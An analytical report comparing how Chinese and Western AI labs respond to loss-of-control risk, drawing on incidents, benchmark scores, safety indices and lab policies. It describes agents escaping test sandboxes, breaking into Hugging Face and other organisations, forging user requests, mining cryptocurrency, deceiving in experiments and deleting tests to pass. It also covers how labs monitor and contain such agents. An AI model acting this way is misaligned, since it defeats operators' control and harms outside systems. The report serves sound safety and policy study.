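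The Korea Times presented them differently in a column on what might happen if Chinese AI goes rogue, quoting "untrustworthy" as a blunt warning alongside cases of agents escaping from tests. There are good reasons for this reading too. DeepSeek imposed a restriction, the agents looked for a way round it, and DeepSeek had to impose another. People who fear loss of control expect this to continue with more capable systems until developers fail to notice a workaround. Forged requests are especially worrying because operators control agents through instructions, and an agent that can imitate those instructions weakens that control.

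DeepSeek has also begun to hand part of the process to the agents. ScienceNet describes an internal cycle in which agents build training environments, new agents train in them, and the stronger agents that result build more environments. The environments are checked before use, but if the checks miss a loophole, the agents trained there will learn to exploit it.

DeepSeek's staff expect the problem to grow. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the company's low-cost model, says that when training used millions of sandboxes at once, the main bottlenecks included "the containment of misbehavior by increasingly capable agents". AI safety researchers also use the word "containment", but here it comes last in a list that begins with data centre capacity.

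A company that had never thought about loss of control would probably have written almost the same paper, because it would have had the same corrupted scores to deal with. The paper is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek can detect and restrain misbehaving agents, but weak evidence that it fears them. On its own, it belongs at step 1 of the concern scale. About ten weeks later, DeepSeek's December 2026 policy named loss of control. It also distinguished models that can deceive from models inclined to, and by then DeepSeek's engineers had seen agents that were inclined to. Someone at the company may well have connected the agents' behavior to loss of control, but the paper does not show it.

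The motive would matter most for rare failures. If an agent tried to evade its restrictions once in 100,000 runs, product quality would hardly suffer, and a team interested only in reliability could reasonably work on something else. At 3 million sandboxes a day, however, that rate would mean about 30 cases daily. A team that feared loss of control would want to examine them, because one might involve a more capable agent and a gap in the defences.

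### What a count of papers misses

Company and university papers are hard to separate. The DeepSeek paper's first author and two of its last four list Tsinghua affiliations, so a count could credit the paper to the company, the university or both. Concordia AI's method would not resolve this, because the last two authors, including Liang, are listed only with DeepSeek, but the third-to-last is also listed with Tsinghua. Zhipu's ties to Tsinghua create the same problem.

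Companies also keep some work private, as DeepSeek reportedly did with its tests for severe risks. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute such secrecy to Beijing's caution. A company facing that caution would find it easier to publish on its software's reliability than on a danger to the public, so a paper's stated motive may be the one that causes the least trouble.

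Counting papers by topic label can overstate or understate research on loss of control. Concordia AI's 2024 count included work on alignment with social norms and on watermarks for AI-generated text, which have little to do with loss of control. It left out papers on smaller models, even if their methods would work on large ones. Qian has argued, according to The Korea Times, that Western observers underestimate Chinese progress on self-improving AI partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. Safety research can be underestimated for the same reason. A search for "alignment" in titles would miss both of DeepSeek's 2026 papers on misbehaving agents, since one title is about sandboxes and the other is about compressing a model's memory.

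## How the labs acted when their models showed dangerous abilities

Research on misbehaving agents helps a company build better products, so it is weak evidence of what the company would give up for safety. When a model it is about to publish turns out to be dangerous, a company has the harder choice of whether to hold the model back, weaken it or release it anyway. Z.ai and Moonshot faced that choice in the summer and autumn of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to stop training.

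### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen its controls.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, so all of the improvement came from later training. Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws in closed environments. But Z.ai wrote in the model card, the page that accompanies the weights, that the model's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected".

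Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A model finds a flaw when it notices, for example, that a program crashes on a very long file name. It exploits the flaw when it writes an attack that uses the crash to take over the computer. CyberGym tests the first skill, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym test the second. Z.ai published these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
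|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (per cent) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (per cent) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* attributes the Claude figures to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 that has no cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. It notes that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results. ExploitGym favours fast models because it has a time limit, and Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 writes almost three times as fast as Kimi K3. ExploitBench limits the number of steps instead, and GLM-5.3 still scored more than twice as high on it as its predecessor.

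Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew far more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This matters for loss of control because a developer that can't predict which abilities training will produce may also be unprepared for a model that can evade its supervisors. Z.ai responded to the narrower problem of keeping the new ability away from criminals.

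### What the review could achieve

During the two weeks, selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments while Z.ai assessed it and strengthened its safeguards. The safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai said that only verified users would have access to the model's most sensitive hacking functions. The company had announced the review's end date before it knew the results, and the press accounts mention no finding that would have made it cancel the release.

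Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had found. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high, according to Axios. The counts cover the whole GLM family, not GLM-5.3 alone.

The ledger helps explain why a short delay could be useful. If a partner uses the model to find a security flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can fix it before criminals can download the same model. But two weeks is a short time for volunteers to check and fix that many flaws, and many users are slow to install fixes.

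Z.ai published the weights in late August. It had acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. The model's Hugging Face page has shown about 410,000 downloads in one month.

Z.ai was also less cautious with a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and released its weights under the permissive MIT licence while GLM-5.3 was still under review. Flash may well be much worse at hacking, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions no comparable review for it.

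Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to the best of his knowledge the delay was "the first time a Chinese lab is publicly justifying a delayed open release" with safety considerations. His organisation later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so he had a connection to the lab, but no earlier example has come to light. He also thought Z.ai was treating openness as an asset in defence. Z.ai had good evidence that openness helps defenders, because Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models declined to help.

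Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the opposite view. Three days after the announcement, he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His worry was reasonable, although OpenAI competes with Z.ai. Axios reported that in the week of the announcement, researchers found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

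### What the delay cost

The delay cost Z.ai little, because customers could already pay to use GLM-5.3 through its online service and coding subscriptions (SemiAnalysis, 2026). The company's shares fell as much as 9 per cent that day, but Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* reported that analysts attributed the fall to investors selling to take profits after recent gains. MiniMax's shares fell 16 per cent, although it had no part in the delay.

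Government pressure may have contributed to the decision, even though the proposed export ban on hacking tools came later. That summer, the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. The day before Z.ai's announcement, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy of security reviews for frontier models. Companies that had reviewed their own models could argue more convincingly that they should be allowed to keep publishing them.

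Z.ai's stated reason for the delay was that other people might do harm with the model, so the delay is at step 1 on the concern scale even though the company gave something up. Withholding the weights of GLM-5.4 because the model resisted control would be step 4.

### Moonshot's responses

Moonshot had received a warning about Kimi K3 a month before Z.ai's announcement. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, examined the model's hacking ability before Moonshot published its weights. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. But in 41 tasks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the model never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 tasks on average. Moonshot still published the weights, which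 was easier to defend for a model well behind the frontier than it would have been for GLM-5.3.

In August, Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, according to NDTV. The Korea Times attributes its account to an American security firm. Most likely the firm reported a loophole in the institute's environment, but only the institute's own account could confirm this. Of Moonshot's incidents, this is the closest to loss of control, because the model itself exceeded its limits. It is also the one Moonshot has said least about, with no known public response.

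Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did respond when the danger was people misusing them. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found in July that it could talk two Kimi models into breaking their safety rules and discussing biological weapons and assassinations. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the models also suggested further ideas, but Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work. Mindgard also warned that hackers could use one of the models to launch attacks from the computers connected to it.

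When the BBC reported the findings in September, Moonshot said it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard. Press accounts from that month mention no result or product change. A review is much less drastic than withdrawing the model, which would not have affected copies people had already downloaded. HuffPost Greece distinguished the Kimi case from recent incidents in which American companies' agents had broken into online services by themselves. In the Kimi case, people had deliberately set out to defeat the safeguards, so the review is at step 1.

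Moonshot gave up more in October, when it limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, making the model weaker on the company's own hacking test. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company filtered out hacking material that it had not deliberately included in the training data. Moonshot said it did this because advancing the frontier of hacking ability with open weights was dangerous, and it named no incident as the trigger.

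Moonshot's measure does more to prevent misuse than Z.ai's delay. Z.ai had added exercises in finding flaws and then needed safeguards to contain the resulting skill, whereas Moonshot removed such exercises. A downloaded copy of Moonshot's model therefore starts with less skill, and a criminal would have to train it to hack instead of just removing its refusals. Moonshot did give up some of its model's ability, but the danger it named was misuse, so this too is step 1.

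### ByteDance's new department

In the second half of 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as its Seed model team and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The department's name makes it sound more relevant to loss of control than it is. Concordia AI called it a "new safety department" in the headline of its 15 October brief.

According to TechNode, the department works mostly on data. It grew out of a global data team formed in 2023, and its tasks include finding and cleaning training data, generating synthetic data, setting standards and evaluating quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, which suggests experience with harmful content rather than misaligned models.

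The report mentions no dangerous ability or incident that prompted the reorganisation, and no sacrifice beyond the reorganisation itself. Good data can make a model safer, and the department may have safety duties that the short report leaves out. But from what is known, the department mainly handles data quality and belongs at step 1 at most. It would be relevant to loss of control if its staff could stop a training run that the Seed team wanted to continue.

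### Why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training

The American pauses followed unauthorised acts by the companies' own agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from ExploitGym, one of the tests in Z.ai's table. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

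OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported on OpenAI's September decisions.

| Company and date | What came before | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
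| Anthropic, August | Break-ins at three organisations during tests | Outside hacking evaluations; riskier training environments, for several weeks |
| OpenAI, late September | An agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests | The model's planned October release |

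The Associated Press instead linked the September training pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. On either account, OpenAI paused training because its agents had acted outside the limits it set.

These decisions are at step 4 because the companies gave up time or a product after their own systems exceeded their authority. OpenAI gave up little more in the first pause than Z.ai did in its delay. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, since OpenAI had planned to release it within weeks.

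Fear of losing control was probably not the only motive for the pauses. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which creates legal risk and embarrassment even for a company unconcerned about superintelligence. By the end of September, an official had confirmed to Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading laboratories. The pauses also came after the harm, and a company that took loss of control seriously enough might have tested whether its sandbox was secure before putting so many hacking agents inside it.

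### Misuse or loss of control

No Chinese lab gave a reason related to loss of control for any decision in these months. Z.ai and Moonshot both worried about what people would do with a model. They focused on release because their models have open weights, but a model may also escape control during training, when developers of open and closed models are equally able to stop training.

Chinese developers had some smaller warnings of this kind. DeepSeek's agents tried to get round access restrictions and forge user requests, and the Alibaba-linked agent ROME diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 describes measures to stop the model from cheating in tests, including limiting which websites it could reach and checking for unauthorised downloads. The card presents all of these as ways to keep scores accurate.

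No lab is known to have paused training over any of these cases. According to Mint, DeepSeek added layers of defence and advises users to restrict agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for significant operations. These are sensible precautions that a company worried about losing control would also want, but such a company might also want to stop training until it understood why its agents kept testing the restrictions.

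Political caution doesn't fully explain why the companies didn't give loss of control as a reason. In May 2026 China's internet regulator issued joint guidelines that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and required developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Z.ai could have cited these guidelines in August, so it more likely left out loss of control because it saw hackers as the problem.

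The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the Chinese companies. Pausing training would be an extreme response to an agent that searched for answers inside a sandbox, and OpenAI presumably saw plenty of such cheating before July without pausing. No Chinese agent is publicly known to have broken into another company's systems by itself.

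## How outsiders grade and test the labs

Z.ai and Moonshot decided for themselves which of their models' dangers to make public. Outsiders have made their own checks, some by grading companies on what they publish and others by testing the models.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades are in the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The latest known edition, Summer 2026, came out in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as governance and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the results. The panel included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng,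 who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing.

The overall scores below run from 0 to 4.3. The December 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition. The existential safety grade measures how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or surpasses people, including the risk of losing control of it. The last column is the institute's count of each company's research publications on extreme risks up to May 2026.

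| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety | Safety publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D | 40 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | 4 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | 0 |
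| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | 0 |

No company did well on existential safety. The reviewers marked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind higher for their research and their support for outside researchers, but thought that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy". Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, "risking an irreversible loss of control". A D+ therefore means that a company has studied the danger more than others have, not that it is less likely to cause it.

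The institute rounds down, so any average below 0.7 becomes an F. Z.ai received Fs in risk assessment, governance and existential safety, but its overall score is too high for all three to be zeros, so at least one reviewer gave it some credit in at least one of these domains.

DeepSeek's score fell by more than half in seven months, but the two editions are not strictly comparable. For the later one, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. The institute graded DeepSeek on V3.2 because the company released V4 after the institute had chosen which companies to cover.

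Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun have no grades because the institute picked companies mainly by their position on a public leaderboard in April 2026, their continued investment and their region. DeepSeek had already dropped out of the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research".

### Evidence on Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek

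The institute published the evidence it gave the reviewers, which is more informative than the grades. Its staff found no public strategy for existential risk from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and no public plan from either company for monitoring the models it uses internally. Neither company answered the survey. But the institute noted that DeepSeek publishes intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, which outside researchers can use to study how the model's behaviour develops.

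The zeros for publications may understate the labs' safety research. The institute excluded research focused on making models more capable, so it might not have counted DeepSeek's infrastructure paper on misbehaving agents even if the paper had appeared in time. It also gave Z.ai a zero, although it praised the company for "some proactive safety research built into products".

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. It said that it had no public strategy for the existential risks of AGI but did have an internal one, and explained that there were still "many uncertainties" about the solutions. It also reported formal rules for models that its own staff use. These are less strict than its rules for public releases, but they cover four dangers:

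- hacking;
- AI research done by the model;
- situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it;
- scheming, in which a model appears to be aligned while pursuing other aims.

Z.ai said it logs everything its staff ask the models and everything the models answer, and keeps the logs for at least 30 days. It analyses them for harmful use and "unexpected attempts by AI", and can edit a suspicious output before anyone acts on it.

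Z.ai also endorsed two principles about the reasoning that models write before they answer. Developers should keep this reasoning readable to people and be cautious about training models not to express undesired thoughts. Suppose a model writes, "I can't fix this, so I'll delete the test." A developer who penalises that sentence may teach the model to delete the test without mentioning it, leaving monitors with less to detect.

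These answers are the clearest sign in Zhipu's record that it worries about its own models. A company concerned only about hackers has little reason to check whether the models its staff use are scheming. If the answers are accurate, they put Zhipu at step 3 of the concern scale, the same as DeepSeek and one step above the rating it earned for the framework it wrote with Concordia AI.

The placing is tentative for two reasons. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it. It also seems to have written the principles itself, since OpenAI endorsed the second one in identical words, and agreeing with a statement takes less thought than writing one.

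### A signature from Zhipu's chief executive

The institute also checked who had signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed it. Six people at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI also signed, but none of them were in their company's leadership. The institute found no signatures from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, xAI or Mistral. It didn't check Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun.

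Only one of the nine companies, a Chinese one, had a chief executive who asked for superintelligence to be banned until it is safe. Zhang's public plans for AGI mention no danger, so he would seem unconcerned judging by his speeches alone.

Zhang may have had less flattering reasons to sign. A ban would stop the leading labs as well as Zhipu, and a company that is behind loses less from a halt. He could also sign without changing anything, because no government was about to impose a ban and Zhipu describes its own goal as AGI rather than superintelligence. Still, a chief executive who wanted only to please investors would hardly ask for a ban on the technology that might follow his product. The signature is at step 2 because there is no sign that it led Zhang to change Zhipu's plans.

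The institute also graded how openly companies talk about extreme risks, but this was only one of ten indicators in its information-sharing domain. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D in that domain and DeepSeek a D-. Several other indicators favour Western companies. For example, the institute recorded whether a company had reported to a scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, and whether it had signed the European Union's code of practice. A low grade in this domain is therefore poor evidence of what a founder says about catastrophe. The reviewers' sharpest remark on that subject was that Mistral was the most dismissive of frontier risk.

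### "Complete passivity"

The institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek almost identical advice. It said that their ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than their own initiative, and that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance was "complete passivity".

Deferring to the government can work for some dangers. Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content, remove illegal output and report it to the authorities, so a company that only obeyed the law would still do a good deal about those problems.

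As of June 2026, the institute had found no binding national rule on loss of control, only statements of intent, such as a 2025 government framework that calls for strictly preventing any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. A company that waited for binding rules before acting would therefore have done nothing about the danger.

The institute itself made the best argument for the companies when it told its reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because regulators expect different things of them. In China, companies often adapt to draft rules and official guidance long before these become binding, whereas American companies tend to publish promises of their own. Outsiders can easily miss work that a company does quietly with a ministry.

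The reviewers' criticism applies most to Alibaba, which has given no public sign that it has decided what would make it halt a model that is improving itself. The criticism applies least to Z.ai, because Z.ai told the institute about internal rules that no regulator had asked for. DeepSeek deserved the criticism in June, but by December it had written its own policy, which it posted for a day.

Companies can also weaken or withdraw the promises they publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index suggests the system of voluntary safety pledges is eroding before governments have replaced it. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause development if its safeguards fell behind. In the second it said only that it might, and in the third it dropped the promise. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its most dangerous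 threshold with one to "develop with mitigations". The Chinese companies had fewer promises to withdraw because they had made fewer, which also partly explains their lower scores.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Model tests avoid some of these problems because a well-written policy can't raise a model's score. Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. It gives each model a Risk Index for each danger and tracks the results over time.

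An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reported record values for all four dangers over the previous year. The cumulative maximum, the highest value any model has reached so far, rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for hacking and 17 per cent for chemical risks. If the riskiest model scored 20 last year and a new one scores 30, the maximum rises by 50 per cent even if every other new model is safer. It can never fall, so it is a good measure of the worst case but not of the typical model.

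In the same summary, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk for all four dangers. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax models rose sharply at first and then declined, at least for hacking. The summary is one of the few outside assessments of MiniMax.

In its results for the first quarter of 2026, published that May, Concordia AI concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. This fits the Chinese companies' own statements, which are mainly about misuse. The companies also have a commercial reason to prevent misuse, since a model that helps a customer build a weapon would cause a scandal, while one that conceals a failed task may go unnoticed. But Concordia AI was describing a trend across the industry, so the result doesn't show that Chinese companies neglect loss of control more than others do.

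In August Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so new tests may account for some of the increase. Newer models had also become much better at hacking that summer, as Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 show, so some of the rise is probably real.

A Risk Index describes a model and gives little evidence of what its makers believe. A careful company with a very capable model might score worse than a careless one with a weak model. Concordia AI is also not a complete outsider, since it wrote a risk framework with Z.ai and assessed V4-Pro at DeepSeek's request, although neither project is evidence that it has treated either company leniently.

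### CAICT's test of coding models

CAICT, the government think tank that helps run the Chinese safety pledge, also tests models. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 open models that write code. Nine were Alibaba's, four Zhipu's and two DeepSeek's, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

CAICT published the full results that November. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, explains that the testers looked for two kinds of problem, malfunctions such as faulty code and misuse such as writing malware. They gave the models three types of task:

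- Text to code. The tester describes a program in words, such as a tool for breaking into a website, and the model writes it. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, models refused less than 40 per cent of the time.
- Code to code. The tester supplies a program and asks for a malicious version. Models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time.
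- Code to text. The model explains a program in words. Models made mistakes here, but CAICT thought the potential for misuse was lower.

CAICT rated two of the 15 models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. It kept most of the individual results anonymous, so readers can't tell which company made the two high-risk models. Only four models did better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. Anywhere from none to all of Zhipu's four models could have done better than medium, and the same is true of DeepSeek's two.

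The tests come from an institution with no interest in making Chinese AI look bad, and they are strong evidence that these companies' safeguards against misuse were weak in 2025. The misuse tests check whether a model obeys a person who wants something harmful, and the malfunction tests check whether its work is correct. Neither measures loss of control, because neither checks whether a model pursues aims of its own.

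CAICT explained in the same report that it has concentrated on such risks because it ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control of AGI "medium-low" priority, considering it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, though it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It also observed that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests tend to check whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values.

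In one of its own tests, CAICT worked with Ant Group, a financial technology company, to examine the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes before it answers. Alignment researchers read such reasoning for signs of deception. CAICT and Ant reported that 6 per cent of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk".

A company that followed CAICT's priorities would have reason to work on hacking and forbidden content first. But CAICT's ranking dates from November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and officials have since put more emphasis on loss of control.

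CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The tests Ding singled out include one of coding models' safety and one of how much coding AI can do autonomously. The autonomy test might be relevant to loss of control, but CAICT lists it under infrastructure, which suggests that it regards autonomy as a useful feature. Companies that expect to fail can also choose not to register.

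### Experiments on deception

The Reuters review of 29 September 2026 is the broadest outside look at whether agents running on Chinese models behave deceptively, but such studies need careful reading. In the contract experiment mentioned earlier, an agent seeking the contract had something to gain by lying, and nothing in the published summary suggests it risked much if caught.

The high rates of false claims therefore show how the agents behave when lying benefits them, not how often a customer's agent lies on an ordinary day. The further increase after the agents had learned from earlier rounds is more worrying, because companies want agents that improve with experience. Liang Wenfeng, Eddie Wu and Jiang Daxin all expect future systems to keep learning in this way.

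The experiment shows that the Chinese companies have reason to be concerned about deception in their models, and the researchers needed only access to the models to find the problem. American models behaved similarly, so the results can't show that the Chinese companies are less concerned about deception than their American competitors.

Reuters found no such agent escaping to the internet by itself or evading shutdown, which is somewhat reassuring, but a review of documents can find only what someone has written down. OpenAI's break-in became public because Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it. If a Chinese company's agent escaped without damaging anyone else's systems, the company would have to report the incident itself for it to become public, as ROME's developers did when their agent began mining cryptocurrency.

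## Whether expecting AGI goes with concern about losing control

Nearly every lab discussed so far says it expects to build AGI, yet the labs are spread over the whole concern scale. That expectation does not by itself make people fear losing control. The table shows the highest step each lab has reached with anything it has said, signed or done.

| Lab | Goal | Highest step | Pledges signed | Framework on severe risks | Papers on extreme risks | Costly acts |
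|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI | 3 | Chinese | Summary posted for a day | 0 | None known |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | AGI | 3, tentative | Seoul, Chinese | Advice to the industry | 0 | Delayed weights for two weeks, over misuse |
| StepFun | AGI | 2, through a co-founder | Neither | None known | Not counted | None known |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence | 1 | Chinese | None known | 4 | Left hacking data out of training, over misuse |
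| Moonshot | AGI | 1 | Neither | None known | Not counted | Weakened a model's hacking, over misuse |
| MiniMax | AGI | 1 | Seoul, Chinese | None known | Not counted | None known |
| Anthropic | AI beyond human level | 4 | Seoul | Yes | 46 | Paused some training and tests |
| OpenAI | AGI | 4 | Seoul | Yes | 28 | Paused training, shelved a model |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | 3 | Seoul | Yes | 40 | Not known |
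| xAI | AGI | 3 | Seoul | Yes | 0 | Not known |
| Meta | Superintelligence | 1 | Seoul | Yes | 9 | Not known |
| Mistral | None declared | 0 | Seoul | None known | 0 | Not known |

The paper counts come from the Future of Life Institute and run up to May 2026. The steps for Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral are rougher than the others because they depend on a few statements and on published frameworks. For example, xAI is at step 3 only because Musk argued that a curious AI would want to keep humanity around.

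### A line through both groups

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only labs known to have lost something because their own systems exceeded their authority. Below them, Chinese and Western labs overlap. DeepSeek and Zhipu are level with Google DeepMind and xAI. Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax are level with Meta, and a French lab ranks lowest.

The Western labs' steps add up to 15 and the Chinese labs' to 11. If we split the 12 numbers at random into two groups of six, the first group would total 15 or more in 243 of the 924 possible splits, or about 26 per cent, so the gap is weak evidence of a national difference. This result depends on two uncertain placings. If we ignore the policy that DeepSeek took down and the survey answers that nobody could verify, DeepSeek falls to step 1 and Zhipu to step 2. The gap then widens, and the chance of one that large falls to about 10 per cent.

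Even a large gap would be weak evidence about the effect of expecting AGI, because almost all the labs expect it. Only Mistral doesn't, and one company can't serve as a comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic are also hardly independent, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But ambition alone doesn't bring concern. In the table, Alibaba and Meta have the most ambitious stated goal, superintelligence, and both are at step 1.

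### Different ideas of AGI

Part of the explanation may be that Chinese labs expect a milder form of AGI. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from the July conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), argues that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world. The American picture, by contrast, is of a sudden explosion of intelligence inside software.

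The natural worry on the Chinese picture is about work, which fits Chen Deli's warning in Wuzhen and the Moonshot technician's fear for his job. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, suggests that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in human-level AI but have not thought much about what comes after it.

Eddie Wu of Alibaba is an exception to the link between thinking past AGI and worrying about control, because he has thought about what comes after AGI and remains cheerful. It is also becoming harder to separate labs that see AGI as a replacement for workers from labs that look further, since a company that plans for a model to train itself is already looking further. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very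 plain idea.

### Scientists who expect powerful AI and warn about it

Several prominent Chinese scientists outside the AGI companies combine high expectations with concern about control.

- Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua, called in June 2025 for attention to "existential risks" from AI, according to MIRI.
- Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.
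- Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed the "AI-45° Law" around the end of 2024. It says that safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other climbs at 45 degrees.
- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He expects AGI in about 2045.
- Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, told the Wuzhen conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when these approached human intelligence, but had lost it while the machines were still crude.

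Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Zhou, Huang and Zhang in detail and finds some of their ideas vague. It also points out that they made most of their remarks in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to impress foreigners. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was therefore wrong when he said in September 2026, according to IT之家, that nobody in China talks about an AI doomsday.

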